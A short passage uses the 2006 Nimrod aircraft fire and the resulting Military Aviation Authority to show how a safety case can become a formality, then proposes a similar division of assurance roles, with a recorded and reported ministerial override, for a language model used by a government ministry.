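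A safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, and had left many hazards unresolved. Britain then created the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator inside the defence ministry but separate from the people who buy and fly aircraft.

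A ministry could divide the work on a language model in a similar way. The buyers and the supplier would write the safety case, and an outside institute would try to find what they had missed. The technical board would decide whether the case was good enough, and the lawyers would carry out their own review. A minister who overruled the board would have to sign the decision, give reasons and send both to a security-cleared committee of parliament.
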